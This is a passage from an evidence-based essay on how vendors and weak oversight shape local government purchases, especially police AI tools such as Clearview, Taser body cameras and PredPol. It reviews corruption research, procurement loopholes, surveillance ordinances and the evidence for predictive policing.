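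This is the most striking evidence that local officials can capture a public programme, but the study did not test what would have happened if a national agency had delivered the chalk. The difference between the ministry and the districts was who was checking. A later survey in Zambia supports this reading. One programme gave every school the same fixed grant, which head teachers understood well, and most of that money arrived. Another let district offices decide how to divide the money, and only about a quarter of it reached the schools.

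After the Ugandan survey, the government began publishing its monthly payments in newspapers, and by 2001 schools were receiving about 80 percent of the grant. *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Reinikka and Svensson) presents the newspaper campaign as highly successful, and the story became a favourite example of the power of publicity. *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context* (Hubbard, 2007) agrees that information helped but points out that much else had changed. The central government had stopped bundling the grant with two dozen others in a single payment. It had also abolished compulsory school fees, which made school funding a national political issue, and foreign donors were demanding proof that the money arrived.

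The average school gained about 60 percentage points, and schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 points more than schools without. The 14-point difference could understate the effect of publicity, since officials may not have known which schools had seen the figures. Even so, crediting the newspapers with the whole improvement would be rash. Hubbard also calculates that the real value of the money diverted fell by only 12 percent, because the grant had grown so much.

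### Auditors and village meetings

If the problem is that nobody is checking, a government can send auditors or invite residents to check. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested both in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than the village's ordinary annual budget. Each project normally had about a 4 percent chance of being inspected by government auditors. Olken chose some villages at random and told them before work began that auditors would definitely come and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

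To measure how much money went missing, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to see how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. They also surveyed local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. He found that 27.7 percent of the spending was missing without a guaranteed audit, compared with 19.2 percent with one. Both figures depend on assumptions about how much material builders normally lose, so the gap between them is more reliable. The gap is still somewhat uncertain, because one way of analysing the data cuts the effect for roads to about 5 percentage points.

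Inviting residents to check the accounts did much less on average. In some villages, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which project leaders explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but the total amount missing barely changed. Theft of wages fell sharply, by 14 to 22 percentage points depending on the analysis, but theft of materials did not. A worker who exposes stolen wages may get his own pay back, whereas the benefit of exposing stolen gravel is a slightly better road, shared by the whole village. The same free-rider problem keeps cities from paying for one another's experiments.

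Other villages also received anonymous comment forms. These reduced the missing money by roughly 5 to 9 points when schools handed them out, but had no effect when neighbourhood heads did. The forms the heads handed out came back with kinder comments, even though those villages had more money missing. The heads seem to have given them to people who already liked the project. A council that relies on the police department to survey residents about a police product could easily get answers biased in the same way.

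The audits worked best alongside local elections. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that a guaranteed audit would cut missing spending to about 6 percent. Central auditors could discover what residents couldn't, but they rarely found enough proof for a prosecution, so voters were probably the main threat to a dishonest village head. Officials also adapted by hiring relatives, since the auditors did not check who had been hired. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

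Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the same data and found that the invitations and comment forms greatly reduced missing money in villages without a guaranteed audit, but that the effect disappeared where auditors were certain to come. Residents may have left monitoring to the auditors. If so, Olken's averages understate what residents can do when nobody else is checking.

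### What capture costs

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, asked how much harm village leaders do when they steer welfare benefits towards themselves and their relatives. They surveyed nearly 4,000 households in 400 Indonesian villages. At a given level of spending (their measure of income), people who held local office and their relatives were 3 to 8 percentage points more likely than others to receive cash, rice or health insurance from existing programmes. Informal leaders such as teachers and clerics were 6 to 7 points less likely to receive them. So the advantage seems to have come from holding office rather than from being prominent in the village.

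They also ran an experiment on a new cash programme for very poor families. In half the villages, the government chose recipients as usual, by scoring each household's possessions and circumstances. In the other half, a village meeting ranked households from poorest to richest. Some meetings were open to everyone and others only to a handful of leaders. Leaders' families got no extra benefits under any method, even when the leaders met alone, possibly because the programme covered only about an eighth of households and a village official can't easily pass for one of the poorest people in the village. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013), capture in the older programmes happened when officials handed out the benefits, after the lists of recipients had been drawn up.

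The harm was small because formal leaders and their relatives were about 15 percent of the population and only 9 percent richer than everyone else, so a leader or relative who received a benefit was usually nearly as poor as the person who missed out. Alatas and colleagues estimate that ending this favouritism would have brought the programmes about half a percentage point closer to their maximum possible benefit. Scoring households properly, with accurate data, would have gained more than 20 times as much.

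A town that buys bad software may likewise lose far more because it cannot test the product than because a vendor did an official a favour. But capture did little harm in these villages because the leaders were so similar to their neighbours. A vendor's interests can differ much more from a town's. Money spent on a useless product leaves the town instead of going to a slightly richer household there, and residents get nothing for it.

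### Comparing levels of government

None of these field studies varied the size of a government. Reinikka and Svensson studied what schools knew, Olken studied audits and participation, and the Indonesian welfare study was about leaders' power and the quality of administration. Mookherjee (2014) reviews dozens of similar studies in *Political Decentralization* and reports that capture is generally worse in communities that are poor, unequal, remote or badly educated. Small places range from having none of these traits to having all of them.

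Higher governments can be biased too. In the Indian state of West Bengal, Mookherjee and Bardhan found that village governments distributed services among their residents about equally well however unequal the village was, though poorer and more unequal villages created fewer jobs with their public works money. But the governments above them also sent these villages less money, which someone looking only within the villages would have missed.

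Russia in the 1990s is a closer parallel to capture by companies. Mookherjee describes research showing that profits, sales and unpaid federal taxes grew faster at firms that received special treatment from regional governments than at other firms. Small businesses developed more slowly in regions where political power was concentrated. Some economists argued that the national government was harder to capture because the closure of any single factory mattered less to it. Mookherjee objects that a formal version of this argument omits the possibility that firms capture the national government as well.

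Comparisons between countries give conflicting results. Fisman and Gatti, in *Decentralization and Corruption*, studied 57 countries using averages for 1980 to 1995. They measured decentralisation by the share of government spending that passes through state and local governments, and corruption by a consultancy's ratings. After they allowed for income, population and civil liberties, more decentralised countries were rated less corrupt. A state and local share 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with a rating about 0.09 better on a scale from 0 to 1.

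Corruption might cause centralisation, because corrupt national governments may refuse to give up control. Fisman and Gatti tried to address this by predicting each country's decentralisation from the origin of its legal system, and the link between decentralisation and lower corruption became stronger. That method works only if legal origin affects corruption only through decentralisation, which is a strong assumption. The main result was also less robust when they measured corruption using German exporters' reports of kickbacks, and Mookherjee notes that it did not hold up when another researcher controlled for the Protestant share of the population.

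Fan, Lin and Treisman (2008), in *Political decentralization and corruption*, preferred to rely on people who might have paid bribes. They used a survey that asked managers at more than 9,000 firms in 80 countries whether firms like theirs had to make irregular payments to get things done. The choice of measure matters a great deal because surveys and ratings can disagree. About 27 percent of managers in both France and Brazil said that officials expected such payments frequently or more often, although the World Bank rated France among the least corrupt countries and Brazil much worse.

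Managers reported more bribery in countries with more tiers of government, and in countries where local governments employed more people relative to their revenue. Fan and colleagues suspect that officials fail to coordinate. If officials at four levels can each demand a bribe without considering what the others take, the total will be higher than a single greedy official would choose. But bribery was less common where local governments had more revenue relative to the economy, and where central governments did.

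These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a country can have few tiers and still give the lowest one a large budget. *Federalism, decentralisation and corruption* (Freille, Haque and Kneller, 2007), which uses data on up to 174 countries, likewise attributes much of the disagreement to researchers overlooking how different kinds of decentralisation interact. But these findings provide little evidence about vendors, because the managers were asked about officials who demand money from firms, whereas a vendor that captures a town is a firm steering the officials. A country could be good at preventing officials from demanding money and still be bad at preventing capture by vendors.

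### Who is watching American governments

American state capitals provide a more useful comparison because some are far from most of the state's people. Campante and Do (2013), in *Isolated Capital Cities, Accountability and Corruption*, found more corruption and worse public services in states with isolated capitals. They also looked for the reason, and the published article (Campante and Do, 2014) reports that newspapers cover state politics more when their readers live closer to the capital. People who live far away know and care less about state politics and are less likely to vote in state elections.

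States with isolated capitals, which get less scrutiny from reporters, also had more money in their campaigns. Bardhan and Mookherjee's formula would predict this, since campaign money is most useful where fewer voters are informed. The evidence is about scrutiny and turnout, though, not size. A large state with a remote capital does badly by this measure, while a small town whose residents can walk to the council chamber might do well if someone reports on the council.

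Fewer reporters now cover state and local government. Campante (2014) warned that the decline of print newspapers was weakening the traditional check on state politicians, and that online media seemed at least as likely to ignore anything far from their audience. A town that loses its only local paper is in a similar position to a remote state capital, even though its officials live nearby. Residents could attend the meeting where the council approves a camera contract, but they may not know it is on the agenda.

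Low turnout gives organised groups more weight even when they spend nothing. Suppose a town has 20,000 eligible voters, and 400 of them work for the police department or live with someone who does. If turnout is 60 percent and all 400 vote, they cast about 3 percent of the ballots. If turnout falls to 15 percent and all 400 still vote, they cast about 13 percent. Turnout that low is plausible because many American towns elect their councils on days when no national office is on the ballot. A vendor can benefit from the department's influence over local elections if the department wants its product.

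Short staffing can also make a government easier to capture. A legislator with nobody to draft or check a bill has good reason to welcome a finished one from a lobbyist, and a police chief with no lawyer or analyst may welcome a vendor's standard contract. Larger governments can be short-staffed too. A state legislature that meets for a few months a year with hardly any staff may be easier for a lobbyist to supply with a bill than a big city's council, even though the state has many more people.

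The source of a government's money also seems to matter. Mookherjee describes another study by Fisman and Gatti, of the fifty American states from 1976 to 1987. States that depended more on federal transfers had higher rates of conviction for abuse of public office, after allowing for factors such as size, income and spending on enforcement. Convictions are an imperfect measure of corruption, because they partly reflect how hard prosecutors look. But the finding matters for police technology because grants often pay for it. When a federal grant covers the first year of a camera contract, local taxpayers have little reason to ask what the cameras cost until the grant runs out.

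## How police acquire AI tools without a council vote

Grants, free trials, gifts, purchases too small to need approval, and other agencies' contracts all let a police department get a new tool before its council has decided whether to have it. Most of these routes are older than AI and exist for sensible reasons, since few people want a council to debate every routine purchase. But if nobody outside the department knows about a tool, other towns can't learn from its use, and the vendor has fewer people to persuade.

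### From need to contract

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities about how their cities buy AI. Most worked in IT or innovation offices, and none worked for a police department. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities, which probably have more safeguards than the average town.

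In an ordinary purchase, a department decides what it needs, and the city publishes a request for proposals that invites companies to bid. Staff then score the bids. In one city, ten employees scored each company from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications, then met to pick three for live demonstrations. The city negotiates a contract with the winner, and often can't use the system until it has signed. Only some cities require the council to approve every contract, so even a fully competitive purchase may never come before elected officials.

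This process works poorly for AI. When cities buy ordinary software, they check its price, security and compatibility with their other systems, and tend to assume that it works. Face-matching software can pass those checks and still identify the wrong people, which staff may discover only when they use it, after the city has signed the contract. Several of the employees regretted terms they had negotiated. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

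### Small purchases, borrowed contracts and no-bid deals

Johnson and colleagues conclude, from interviews rather than a count, that cities get most of their AI without a formal competition. Many cities let employees spend up to a fixed amount on a city purchasing card without bids or negotiation. One procurement director said the limit helps focus attention on the riskiest projects, but it judges risk by price, which is a poor measure for AI. One city piloted a generative AI tool for $5, and an employee in another used a free transcription service that could have exposed residents' information to its vendor.

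One city's IT director said his office could barely see what departments bought below the city's purchasing limit, which is in the tens of thousands of dollars. The city also let its police department choose technology without consulting the IT office.

A department can also use a contract that another government has negotiated, which buyers call piggybacking. This saves months of work, but the department often accepts the original terms, including any that favor the vendor. The GovAI Coalition (2025), a network of public agencies that share advice on AI, reported that its members had submitted more than 100 contracts for joint purchasing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, complains that vendors use such agreements to avoid competitive bidding.

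Purchasing rules usually allow a city to skip bidding when only one company can supply what it needs. *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* (Joh 2017) describes how Taser, a maker of stun guns and body cameras, used this exception. A Taser representative emailed police officials in Richmond, Virginia, to point out the relevant passage in the state's purchasing guide. In December 2015 the department signed a $2.4 million no-bid contract. Taser had about three-quarters of the American market for police body cameras, and other companies had the rest. Open bidding would have shown whether any of them could meet Richmond's needs for less.

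### Clearview's free trials

Clearview AI sells facial recognition software that searches billions of photos the company copied from social media and other websites. Between the summer of 2019 and February 2020, any police officer could sign up for a free trial without a supervisor's approval. The company told police in Lakeland, Florida, that installation took one minute and came with "No strings attached". Most trials gave officers unlimited searches for 30 days. The company hoped that those who liked the product would press their departments to pay for it.

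In 2021 BuzzFeed News reported on leaked data about searches made with Clearview's facial recognition software from 2018 to February 2020. The data listed nearly 340,000 searches by 1,803 publicly funded agencies, most of which had not been publicly linked to Clearview before. Reporters contacted every agency, and 337 confirmed that employees had used or tested the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not respond. BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* cautions that Clearview neither verified nor disputed the data and that some searches were only tests. Somebody at each of the 1,803 agencies apparently tried the software at least once, but far fewer agencies may have used it in investigations.

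Nobody counted how many chiefs or councils knew that their police employees were using Clearview. Officials at 34 agencies told BuzzFeed News that they had found employees using it without approval. Representatives of 69 agencies first denied any use, then discovered that they were wrong. If those 69 are among the 337 agencies that eventually confirmed use, about one in five of the confirmed users had not known about it at first. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers couldn't sign up on their own, then found that several had.

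The clearest conflict with elected officials came in Alameda, California. In August 2019 a police officer warned one of Clearview's founders that the department faced "an uphill battle" to get a paid contract approved. The founder replied by attacking critics of facial recognition and praising his product. That December the council voted to ban the technology, but officers kept using Clearview until at least February 2020. The council's control of the budget didn't prevent this because officers were using a free trial, which required no payment.

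The trials taught other governments very little. Hundreds of departments had tried Clearview's software, but nobody pooled their results. Detectives in one department found it useful in child exploitation cases, while another department stopped using it because of doubts about its reliability and privacy. Police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, were paying $4,000 a year, a price that would have been well below the spending limit in the IT director's city. They rarely got a match, partly because pictures from ordinary crime scenes were too poor. Clearview advertised "100% accurate" results across all demographic groups but gave reporters no independent evidence.

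Utah's public safety department tested Clearview but decided not to buy it because the company would not explain where its photographs came from. The department then worked with legislators on a bill that barred state agencies from accepting free trials of this kind. After March 2020, Clearview began requiring a supervisor's approval for trials.

EFF calls such free trials a "pilot loophole", because when the bill arrives, paying it looks like continuing an existing service. That is plausible for cameras on poles, which someone has to take down. It was less of a problem with Clearview, since several departments let their trials lapse.

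### Grants and gifts

*Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) argues that federal grants let police departments expand their surveillance without any clear local decision to do so. Congress greatly increased this funding after the September 2001 attacks, and two Homeland Security programmes alone awarded $18.3 billion between 2003 and 2014. The programmes in Crump's three case studies did not require elected officials to decide what police bought. Police can also use equipment acquired to prevent terrorism in routine investigations, so a national security programme can change everyday policing.

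In 2008 Seattle's council authorised its police chief to accept a grant of about $3.6 million to train emergency workers to respond to terrorism. The police spent about $82,500 of it, or 2 percent, on a surveillance drone. Council members didn't know when they voted that the grant would pay for a drone, and they learned of the purchase from the news in 2012. EFF had sued the national aviation regulator for its list of drone operators, which included Seattle's police. The drone could fly for only about ten minutes and was too loud for secret surveillance, so Crump doubts that it was very useful or much of a threat. Public anger still led the mayor to end the programme.

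Seattle had handled its park cameras much better. The police had put cameras in one park without telling the council, using money from a source the council had not thought to forbid. The council then agreed to a 21-month trial in three more parks. A city auditor found no evidence that the cameras reduced crime, and the council ordered their removal. This is close to what supporters of the laboratory argument promise, and it depended on the council setting a time limit and an auditor checking the results.

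Crump's other cases are Oakland, where the council spent two minutes reviewing a centre that would link the city's surveillance systems, and San Diego, where elected officials were dimly aware of a facial recognition programme. She chose all three because journalists or campaigners had exposed what happened, so the cases can't show how common such purchases are. The danger also differs from the one Madison described, because federal money and priorities weakened local control and no vendor had to win over the council. Crump thinks local officials should make these decisions because they know local crime, their own police and what residents will accept.

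Private gifts can also let police acquire AI tools without a council vote. A police foundation, which is a charity that raises money for a particular police department, can buy equipment and donate it, so the purchase may never appear in the city's budget. A company can also give its product away, as Palantir did when it gave New Orleans predictive policing software. Donors may want to help the police, but a donor that makes the product may also hope for a paid contract later. Cities can require oversight of gifts. One of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied requires a written contract and a central review even for a gift.

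### What vendors withhold

A city that follows the formal process may still learn little about what it is buying. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused to answer basic questions. Cities could not get access to models or training data, or find out whether that data contained copyrighted material. Some vendors would not say whether they would train their own models on the city's data. Vendors also refused three employees' requests for accuracy figures by demographic group, which a city would need to judge whether a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

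The effect of a vendor's refusal to disclose information depended on whether the city's reviewers could block the purchase. Rebecca (a pseudonym), one city's data chief, worked under a policy that required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she rejected the product, because the policy defined that answer as unacceptable and she had the authority to act on it. Staff in other cities did similar reviews but could not block purchases, and many products were bought even though their vendors had failed to meet the cities' standards.

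Some vendors also control what police can disclose or change after the sale. Joh describes secrecy agreements covering stingrays, devices that imitate a phone tower to locate nearby phones. A 2011 agreement required Baltimore's police to seek dismissal of a criminal case if the FBI asked, rather than reveal information about the device. Joh holds the manufacturer, Harris Corporation, most responsible for the secrecy because it had asked national regulators for confidentiality. But the FBI helped enforce the agreements, so they are weak evidence that a vendor captured a city by itself.

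Joh's other examples depend less on a national agency. Intrado sold police a program that scored how dangerous a person might be, but it treated the method as a trade secret, so officers could not know how the program produced the scores they relied on. Taser influenced policing through the design of its cameras. When police in Charlotte, North Carolina, killed Keith Lamont Scott in 2016, an officer's camera saved the 30 seconds before he switched it on, but without sound. A different design could have recorded what the officers said before they fired. Storage also ties a department to its supplier. In Birmingham, Alabama, the cameras made up about $180,000 of a five-year, $889,000 contract that also covered storing and managing the video.

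### Capture or too few staff

Many of these failures can happen without any scheming by a vendor. *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (Jordan, 2026), a National League of Cities article, reports that 96 percent of mayors are interested in using AI but only 10 percent have assigned staff to it. Only 9 percent of local governments have formal policies on their own use of AI. One procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues that she didn't know the risks of AI and so could not protect her city from them.

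But a shortage of staff can't be the whole explanation, because large agencies with plenty of lawyers also lost track of Clearview. According to the leaked data, more than 40 people in New York City's police department ran over 11,000 searches, and people at more than 20 FBI offices used it too. The Los Angeles police found that over 25 of their officers and investigators had used it without authorisation. In an agency of any size, a free trial gets past the usual checks if one employee can accept a product alone, though a small town may be less likely to find out.

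There is good evidence that Clearview and Taser each had a route of influence. Clearview went directly to individual officers, and Taser advised a department on how to avoid bidding. It is harder to show that informed residents would have rejected the result. The case is strongest in Alameda, where the council had voted against the technology, but officers may have kept using Clearview simply because they liked it. In Richmond, residents might well have wanted body cameras, which many people were demanding after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. If so, Taser's influence at most deprived them of a better price or a better camera, which would be weak capture at worst.

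In Seattle, by contrast, residents' opposition ended the drone programme once they knew about it, but there is no sign that the manufacturer had steered the purchase. For most tools police acquire in these ways, nobody can tell what residents would have chosen, because they were not asked.

### Surveillance ordinances

In 2013, after the drone affair, Seattle's council passed the first ordinance that required city agencies to get its approval before deploying surveillance technology. Civil liberties groups have since promoted similar laws elsewhere. The ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit*, which contains a model ordinance, calls for public debate before a department even seeks funding. Under that rule, the public would have learned about Seattle's drone before the grant arrived. The council must then decide whether the benefits outweigh the expense and the harm to civil liberties,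 and approve enforceable rules for the tool's use. Annual reports allow the council to reconsider its decision.

By February 2020, 15 places had passed such ordinances, according to *New CCOPS on the Beat*, a report by S.T.O.P., an advocacy group that supports them. The report found early signs that the laws were giving the public more information. Not all of these laws give the council a veto. Restore The Fourth's *What are surveillance oversight ordinances?* notes that New York City's charter does not let its council refuse a police technology.

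The best evidence on how such a law works in practice is *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit of San Francisco's 2019 ordinance by the city Controller's Office. Departments had until December 2019 to propose rules for the surveillance tools they already had. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, did not approve the first set until July 2021. By August 2024 the city had rules for 53 technologies, but the auditors found that 31 tools in use since before the law still had none, including 22 owned by the police.

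The auditors partly blamed the law's design. Every tool goes through the same process regardless of its privacy risk, and no office is responsible for checking that departments comply. San José requires more review for riskier tools and council approval only for high-risk uses. This should leave staff more time to review police technology, although a department might be tempted to describe its tools as low-risk.

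San Francisco's ordinance has still been useful because it forced the city to publish an inventory of its surveillance tools. Without that inventory, the auditors could hardly have counted the 31 tools that lack rules. But more information doesn't always lead residents to want more control. In March 2024, the city's voters approved a measure that lets police use a new surveillance technology for at least a year before the board approves any rules for it.

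Johnson and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that these laws change how staff think. Employees in cities with privacy or surveillance policies asked vendors about matters such as consent for training data, while employees elsewhere spoke more favourably about policing technology. The policies may have caused this difference, or cities already worried about surveillance may have been more likely to adopt them. An approval rule also can't stop a purchase the council never hears about. If Alameda's officers ignored an outright ban, they might have ignored a reporting requirement too.

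### Pooling questions and contracts

The GovAI Coalition tries to give small governments more influence with vendors. San José's staff proposed it in 2023 after companies hesitated to answer their questions about privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition now includes more than 900 agencies and will become an independent non-profit.

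The GovAI Coalition's main tool for questioning vendors is its *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form with 23 questions on subjects such as what the system is for, how the vendor trained it and what data it used. The Coalition also offers standard contract terms that require vendors to fix failures and let governments monitor performance. A town with no AI specialist can use both for free.

The answers have been disappointing. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who fill them in or use them. On a three-point scale, vendors scored best on explaining what their products were for, but 22 of the 39 forms got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though most of these named or described a measure. One vendor reported 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing", which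 a buyer cannot check.

The form's design partly explains this. Vendors filled it out voluntarily and the Coalition publishes many of the answers, so vendors worried about lawsuits and competitors, and many treated the form as an advertisement. The Coalition mainly checked whether forms were complete and left each agency to judge the answers, which is difficult even when the vendor is candid. A privacy manager in the earlier study asked how her department was supposed to know whether a reported performance score was good.

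Agencies can also share questions much more easily than they can share the burden of refusing to buy. This is the same free-rider problem, since a city that rejects a vendor for not answering loses the product, while all 900 agencies benefit from any improvement in the vendor's answers. The Coalition would have much more bargaining power if its members agreed not to buy from vendors that left the performance questions blank. Most of the seven cities in the earlier study planned to adopt only the parts of its templates that mattered most to them.

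Kuehnert and colleagues found the forms more useful for starting a conversation. When a vendor writes that people review the system's output for bias, a buyer can ask who those people are and what they check. But that works only if somebody is reviewing the purchase. Cities usually use the forms and contract terms during formal bidding or negotiation, which small purchases and free trials skip. Three of the seven cities had therefore set up a separate AI review that could also cover free and cheap tools. One built the review into the online system that handles all its purchases, and its staff were fairly confident they would catch any AI tool that came through it.

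## Predictive policing contracts, from Santa Cruz to Plainfield

A town that can't test a product can ask other towns how well it worked, but their answers can be unreliable. For more than ten years, American police departments bought PredPol, a program that forecast where crimes would happen. Researchers, auditors and journalists eventually examined it or its rivals, but much of what buyers heard came from the company, or from customers whose contracts required them to promote the product. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

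### How the software chose its squares

PredPol grew out of joint work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), police chief Bill Bratton sent a lieutenant to the university to look for research that could help fight crime. The lieutenant found Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist, who developed an algorithm with the mathematician George Mohler. The National Science Foundation paid more than $1.7 million for the academic research, and investors later put $3.7 million into the company the two men founded.

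The mathematics comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks nearby, and a burglary seems to raise the risk of another on the same block for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, model this with a self-exciting point process, which means a stream of events in which each event makes more events likely. The software divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and estimates the rate of crime in each:

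λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in square n at time t. The background rate, μₙ, reflects how much crime the square had over the past year. The sum adds a contribution from each earlier crime in the square, committed at time tᵢ. On average, each crime sets off θ more, and ω controls how quickly the extra risk fades.

Nobody knows which burglaries set off which others, so the software estimates this. It starts by guessing the three parameters and calculates the probability that each crime came from the background rate or from a particular earlier crime. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Every morning it ranks the squares, and officers get a map of the top 20 for their shift.

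Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A quiet square has a background rate of 0.005 crimes a day and had a break-in yesterday. The break-in adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, for a total of 0.023. A busier square has a background rate of 0.015 and no recent crimes, so the quiet square ranks above it until about a week after the break-in. But the quiet square has only about a 2 percent chance of a crime today, so even with a perfect model, most of the boxes on the map will see no crime on a given day.

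The software's map changed slowly. In one Los Angeles division, 97 percent of its boxes stayed the same from one day to the next, and 62 percent were still there after 30 days. Officers mostly got a list of places with long-standing crime problems.

### When patrols produce the data

Patrols can distort the records the model learns from. Suppose two squares each have ten offences a month, and residents report four in each. One month, by chance, residents of one square report five. The software sends officers there, and they notice one offence a month that nobody would have reported. That square now records five offences a month and the other records four, so the software keeps ranking it higher even though both have the same amount of crime.

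Patrols can also lower the square's count if they deter crime. Which effect is larger probably depends on the type of crime. Victims report most of the burglaries that police hear about, while officers usually discover drug offences by looking for them. PredPol therefore advised customers not to forecast drug crimes, but The Markup found four places that forecast them between 2018 and 2021. The police chief of one, Piscataway, New Jersey, didn't recall receiving that advice.

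The best-known demonstration of the problem is a 2016 simulation using drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The Markup (2021) recounts in its methodology that the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed the records into PredPol's published algorithm. It would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. Oakland's police never acted on the forecasts.

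PredPol's founders described both problems in a 2018 paper. They acknowledged that such algorithms can create a feedback loop in areas that police already watch, and calculated that theirs would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400 percent more than white ones. A modified version spread the forecasts more evenly but was less accurate. The company kept the original, and its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, argued that the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. Elected governments might have wanted to make that trade-off themselves, but MacDonald said the company did not give the paper to its police customers, because it was independent academic work.

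Evidence of a feedback loop in practice is thin. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares forecasts with arrests by 11 departments. Arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. Officers may have been patrolling those places anyway, or ignoring the software.

### Santa Cruz adopts the software, then bans it

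Santa Cruz, a city on the California coast, began testing the software in 2011. Popular Science's *The Santa Cruz Experiment* (2011) describes Mohler working from a spreadsheet of 4,300 break-ins to homes and vehicles since 2006. In the first year, burglaries fell by 11 percent and robberies by 27 percent, according to a Forbes article reprinted by Santa Cruz Tech Beat (2015). But crime had been falling across the country for a decade and the city had no comparison group, so these figures don't show that the software caused the drop. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) points out that reported crime in Santa Cruz then rose by 20 percent in 2012.

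The Santa Cruz police stopped using the software in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief. On June 23, 2020, the city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing and facial recognition. The final vote was set for August 11, according to *Santa Cruz becomes first U.S. city to approve ban on predictive policing* (Ibarra, 2020). The Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020) also describes the ban as the country's first.

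The reasons given for the ban had little to do with what had happened in Santa Cruz. The mayor, Justin Cummings, told the public radio station KQED that biased policing produces biased data. Mills supported a ban until the technology could be "peer reviewed and scientifically proven". After six years of using the software, the city apparently had no results that either man could cite for or against it.

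The vote shows that a small government can reject a local vendor. PredPol had its headquarters in Santa Cruz (Asher-Schapiro, 2020, *In a U.S. first, Santa Cruz set to ban predictive policing technology*), and the council still banned its main product with no votes against. The ban had little effect on the city, because its police had given up the software three years earlier. Santa Cruz Works' *PredPol*, a local defence of the company, predicted that the ban would hardly affect the company either, because forecasting was only about 10 percent of the product.

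### Customers who had to promote the product

By 2015 PredPol had sold about 60 software packages, according to Route Fifty (2015), at prices from $10,000 to $150,000 or more depending on the size of the community. Some of those customers also agreed to help with sales. In 2013 the newspaper SF Weekly obtained the contract that Alhambra, a city near Los Angeles, had signed the year before for $27,500. The contract, as Techdirt quotes it, required Alhambra to "provide testimonials, as requested by PredPol", introduce the company to other agencies, host visitors, and take part in joint marketing, including press conferences and trade shows. The quoted clauses don't mention a discount in return. PredPol later named Alhambra in a press release about cities that were "seeing results".

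Suppose half of all police products work, and that 80 percent of chiefs whose product works praise it publicly, as do 10 percent of chiefs whose product doesn't. A town that hears a chief's praise can put the chance that the product works at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent. If a contract requires every chief to praise the product, the praise carries no information and the chance stays at 50 percent. But a town that doesn't know about the requirement will still believe 89 percent. Asking more customers makes the error worse, because each new testimonial raises the town's confidence.

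The clauses gave other towns a reason to distrust any chief's recommendation, even though real chiefs had more freedom than those in the example and some were no doubt happy to recommend the product. PredPol also sent dozens of departments news articles about the success of predictive policing in Los Angeles. Police there told SF Weekly that they used PredPol's software, but the department said it had no contract with the company. PredPol gave the mayor and council of Columbia, South Carolina, a confidential briefing packet with graphs of Los Angeles's results.

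Larger departments could demand better evidence. When PredPol approached San Francisco's police, their chief information officer, Susan Merritt, asked whether it could forecast homicides, and the company admitted it could not. By late 2013 the department still had not signed a contract. New York City's police tried the method on their own records, supplying seven years of crime complaints for a test under PredPol's *Predictive Analytics Test Project Gift Agreement*. According to Azavea's *HunchLab Demonstration Project*, a rival product, HunchLab, offered New York a discount partly in return for feedback, which is a much better condition for a discount than a testimonial because feedback can be negative.

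But big departments aren't always careful buyers. George Turner, the Atlanta police chief who adopted PredPol in 2013, told Forbes he was "not really concerned about the formulas".

### The company founders' trial

The best evidence for PredPol is the trial by Mohler and colleagues in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, the software and a police crime analyst separately drew maps with the same number of boxes. A random draw decided which map patrol officers received, and they did not know there were two kinds. Officers visited the boxes when they had time. The trial covered 510 days and counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles.

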